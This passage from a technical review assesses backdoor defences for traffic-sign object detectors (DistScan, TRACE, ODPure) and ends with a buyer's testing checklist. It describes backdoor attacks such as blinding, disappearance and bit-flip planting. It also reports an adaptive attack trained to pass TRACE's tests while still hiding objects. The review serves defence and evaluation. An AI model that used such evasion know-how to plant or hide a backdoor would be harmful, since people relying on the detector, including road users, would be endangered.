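|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, VOC | 97.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sponge, COCO | 91.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Blinding, VOC | 100% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| Blinding, COCO | 94.4% | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Global misclassification, VOC | 91.7% | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| Global misclassification, COCO | 100% | 58.3% | 50.0% |

ODSCAN was poorly suited to these attacks because it searches for a trigger that changes one class into another. It also assumes the trigger is a single-colour patch, while some of the triggers were patterned. In further tests that included BadDet's generation, regional misclassification and disappearance attacks, ODSCAN's mean AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.73 for the module comparison and 0.87 for DistScan. These results come from the paper that introduced a rival method, so they are weak evidence of how well ODSCAN detects the attacks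 it was built for.

The module comparison had an AUROC of 0 on Sponge because every backdoored model showed less disagreement between modules than every clean model, the reverse of the pattern the method relies on. A defender who knew the attack could flag low disagreement instead, but that rule would then fail against Blinding.

DistScan's own results probably overstate how well it works. Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to give the highest accuracy on the same models they used for testing, although they also tried setting it from clean models alone. Each test had only 18 clean models, so zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. The main tests also excluded attacks that left the detector with an mAP of 5% or more on triggered images. That would rule out a backdoor that hides only stop signs, which might shift the class counts much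 less than the attacks tested.

The settings also affect accuracy, especially for two-stage detectors. Faster R-CNN had to be tested on cropped images of single objects. Using randomly chosen whole images from VOC instead reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 67.6%. On COCO, raising the minimum confidence for counting a box from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%.

DistScan doesn't require the model's weights, but the defender needs the early boxes, ten clean examples of each class for Faster R-CNN, and the number of training examples in each class. A company that outsourced training knows those numbers because it supplied the data, but one that downloads a model has to trust the publisher, who could report false counts that match the backdoored model's predictions. Wang and colleagues' tests did not include traffic signs.

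### TRACE

TRACE, a method by Zhang and colleagues, checks each image while the detector is in use, without access to the detector's weights or training data. It combines two tests, one for triggers that create a false or wrong detection and one for triggers that hide an object.

In the first test, TRACE faintly blends the frame with different backgrounds and measures how much each detection's confidence varies. A detector relies partly on an object's surroundings, so an ordinary object's score usually changes with the background, while a trigger's score stays nearly the same.

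A stop sign is also suspiciously stable, because its shape and colour are so uniform that the detector recognises it with high confidence in almost any setting. TRACE therefore compares each stable object with a reference picture of its reported class and ignores the object if the two look similar enough.

This filter is probably riskier for a sign detector than for a general one, because nearly every object in a sign dataset has a standard design. If a backdoor makes the detector read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, the sign will still closely resemble the reference picture for 80 km/h, and the filter might discard it.

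The second test takes advantage of the same property of stop signs. TRACE pastes a stop-sign image at many positions in the frame and records how confidently the detector recognises it. On a clean frame, the confidence hardly changes. Near a trigger that hides objects, it drops sharply, then recovers if the pasted sign covers the trigger. Covering the trigger can also let the detector find an object that the trigger had hidden.

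The final score is

σ(variation of the second test) − σ(variation of the first test)

where σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means that the frame is suspicious.

On the synthetic signs, TRACE averaged an AUROC of 0.914 over the seven attacks, all on YOLOv5. It did best against attacks with an added trigger, such as regional misclassification (0.944) and Blinding (0.941). Its lowest reported score was 0.853, for an attack triggered by two ordinary objects appearing together. On COCO, it averaged 0.849 for Faster R-CNN and 0.824 for DETR. The sign results come from the kind of detector on which TRACE works best, so they don't show how well it would protect a two-stage system.

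Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker train the detector to behave normally under TRACE's tests. They conclude that the attacker gives up too much by doing this, but the results for disappearance attacks are less reassuring. At one setting, TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.576, little better than guessing, while the attack still hid objects 75.2% of the time. The rate was 89.3% when the attacker made almost no effort to evade TRACE, and many attackers would accept that reduction.

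Speed is another obstacle. The recommended settings require about 80 extra runs of the detector per frame. Based on the times in *Detector Collapse*, these runs would take about 0.4 seconds with YOLOv5 and six seconds with Faster R-CNN. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 80 metres in six seconds, so it could pass the sign before the check finished.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Even a fast and accurate run-time check can produce mostly false alarms, because cars see so few triggered signs. Suppose a car passes 10,000 ordinary signs and one triggered sign. The check wrongly flags 1% of ordinary signs and correctly flags 95% of triggered ones. It will produce about 100 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is

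0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real. If the system checked every frame separately, a 1% rate would produce 1,080 false alarms in an hour of video at 30 frames a second, although many would come from the same few signs.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the car does with a flagged sign. If it ignores every flagged sign, it ignores 100 genuine signs, possibly including stop signs, for each wrong reading it avoids. If it only saves the images for someone to review later, 101 images per triggered sign is manageable. The review would come too late to help that car, but it could reveal the trigger to the manufacturer.

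The published scores for TRACE don't show how many attacks it would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its average F1 score on the synthetic signs was 0.899. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of triggered images that are flagged. If both shares were 0.9 and half the test images had triggers, the false-alarm rate would be 10%, or 1,000 false alarms for the car in the example.

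### Repairing the image

ODPure tries to remove the trigger from every frame, which avoids having to choose between trusting a suspicious frame and discarding it. It needs only enough access to the model to submit images and read the resulting boxes.

The defence first makes 45 damaged copies of the frame, using 15 effects such as blur, noise and snow at three strengths each. An image-restoration model then repairs every copy. The idea is that the damage often breaks the trigger, and the restoration model, which has learned what ordinary pictures look like, rebuilds a sign or a car better than the trigger.

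The detector processes all 45 repaired copies, and ODPure groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. It uses the distance

D = (1 − IoU) + d

where d is the distance between the centres of two boxes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Like Guo and colleagues' method, it uses DBSCAN to find the groups. An object normally needs about ten matching boxes to count, and the system then keeps the most confident one. A false detection that appears in only a few copies disappears.

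Zeng and colleagues tested this on COCO and VOC with three BadDet-style attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on COCO before and after the defence, first for a chessboard trigger and then for a plain white patch.

| Attack and detector | Chessboard, before | Chessboard, after | White patch, before | White patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, YOLOv5 | 94.6% | 1.5% | 95.0% | 62.3% |
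| Misclassification, Faster R-CNN | 91.9% | 16.3% | 91.1% | 70.9% |
| Disappearance, YOLOv5 | 99.9% | 25.4% | 96.1% | 56.4% |
| Disappearance, Faster R-CNN | 81.7% | 28.0% | 86.6% | 38.5% |
| Generation, YOLOv5 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 88.2% | 57.0% |
| Generation, Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 51.2% |

The chessboard results are good, and mAP stayed close to its clean level. The white patch is the more relevant test for road signs, because a plain sticker is one of the easiest triggers to put on a sign. Zeng and colleagues explain that a patch with no texture is harder for the effects to break. They claim a reduction in attack success of more than 60% even against this trigger, but the largest relative reduction in their results is about 56%. ODPure did better when the trigger was a picture of a Poké Ball, leaving attack success rates of 12% to 35% on COCO.

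ODPure could also leave a misclassified sign with two labels. It groups boxes separately for each class, so if the detector labels the sign "stop" in 25 copies and "give way" in 15, both groups are large enough to keep.

The process takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 208 metres in that time. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it for offline safety audits and cleaning datasets, and they expect faster restoration models to make it practical in vehicles. They did not test it on traffic signs, where a restoration model might rebuild a small, blurred digit incorrectly.

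### What a buyer can check

A company that buys a sign recogniser can start by asking who collected and labelled the images, who trained the model, and which pre-trained weights they used. A digital signature can show that the file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier is honest or that the supplier's own data was clean.

The buyer also has to protect the weights after installation. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that plant a backdoor, or activate a hidden one, by changing a single bit while the model is in use. Checking the downloaded file's checksum wouldn't reveal a later change in memory, so the buyer would need to check the weights there too.

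Retraining on trusted images is worth doing, preferably after pruning and with every layer free to change. It does not prove that the backdoor has gone, since many backdoors survived ordinary retraining in Dunnett and colleagues' repair experiment. Training a new network from random weights avoids anything hidden in the old ones, but it takes far more computing time and is only as safe as the new training data.

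The buyer should then test each stage separately. In a cascade, this means running the detector on whole street frames and counting how many signs of each class it finds, then running the classifier on hand-cut crops. A third test should run the classifier on the detector's own crops. With a network like Faster R-CNN, the buyer can compare the "object" scores from the proposal stage with the final classes.

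Accuracy needs to be reported for each class because the average can hide a drop in the target class, as in *BadNets*. *Fine-Pruning* mentions an earlier suggestion to use such a drop as a warning sign. A drop justifies investigation but doesn't prove an attack, since it can have other causes.

Each test should include signs with and without ordinary stickers in several colours, sizes and positions. The buyer can run the same images through a second model from an unrelated supplier to see how many errors come from the stickers themselves rather than a backdoor. For detectors, the buyer should count both wrong labels and missing correct ones, since some backdoored models report the wrong label alongside the correct one. A sticker test won't activate a backdoor that responds only to a laser spot or to fluorescent ink under ultraviolet light, so those need separate tests.
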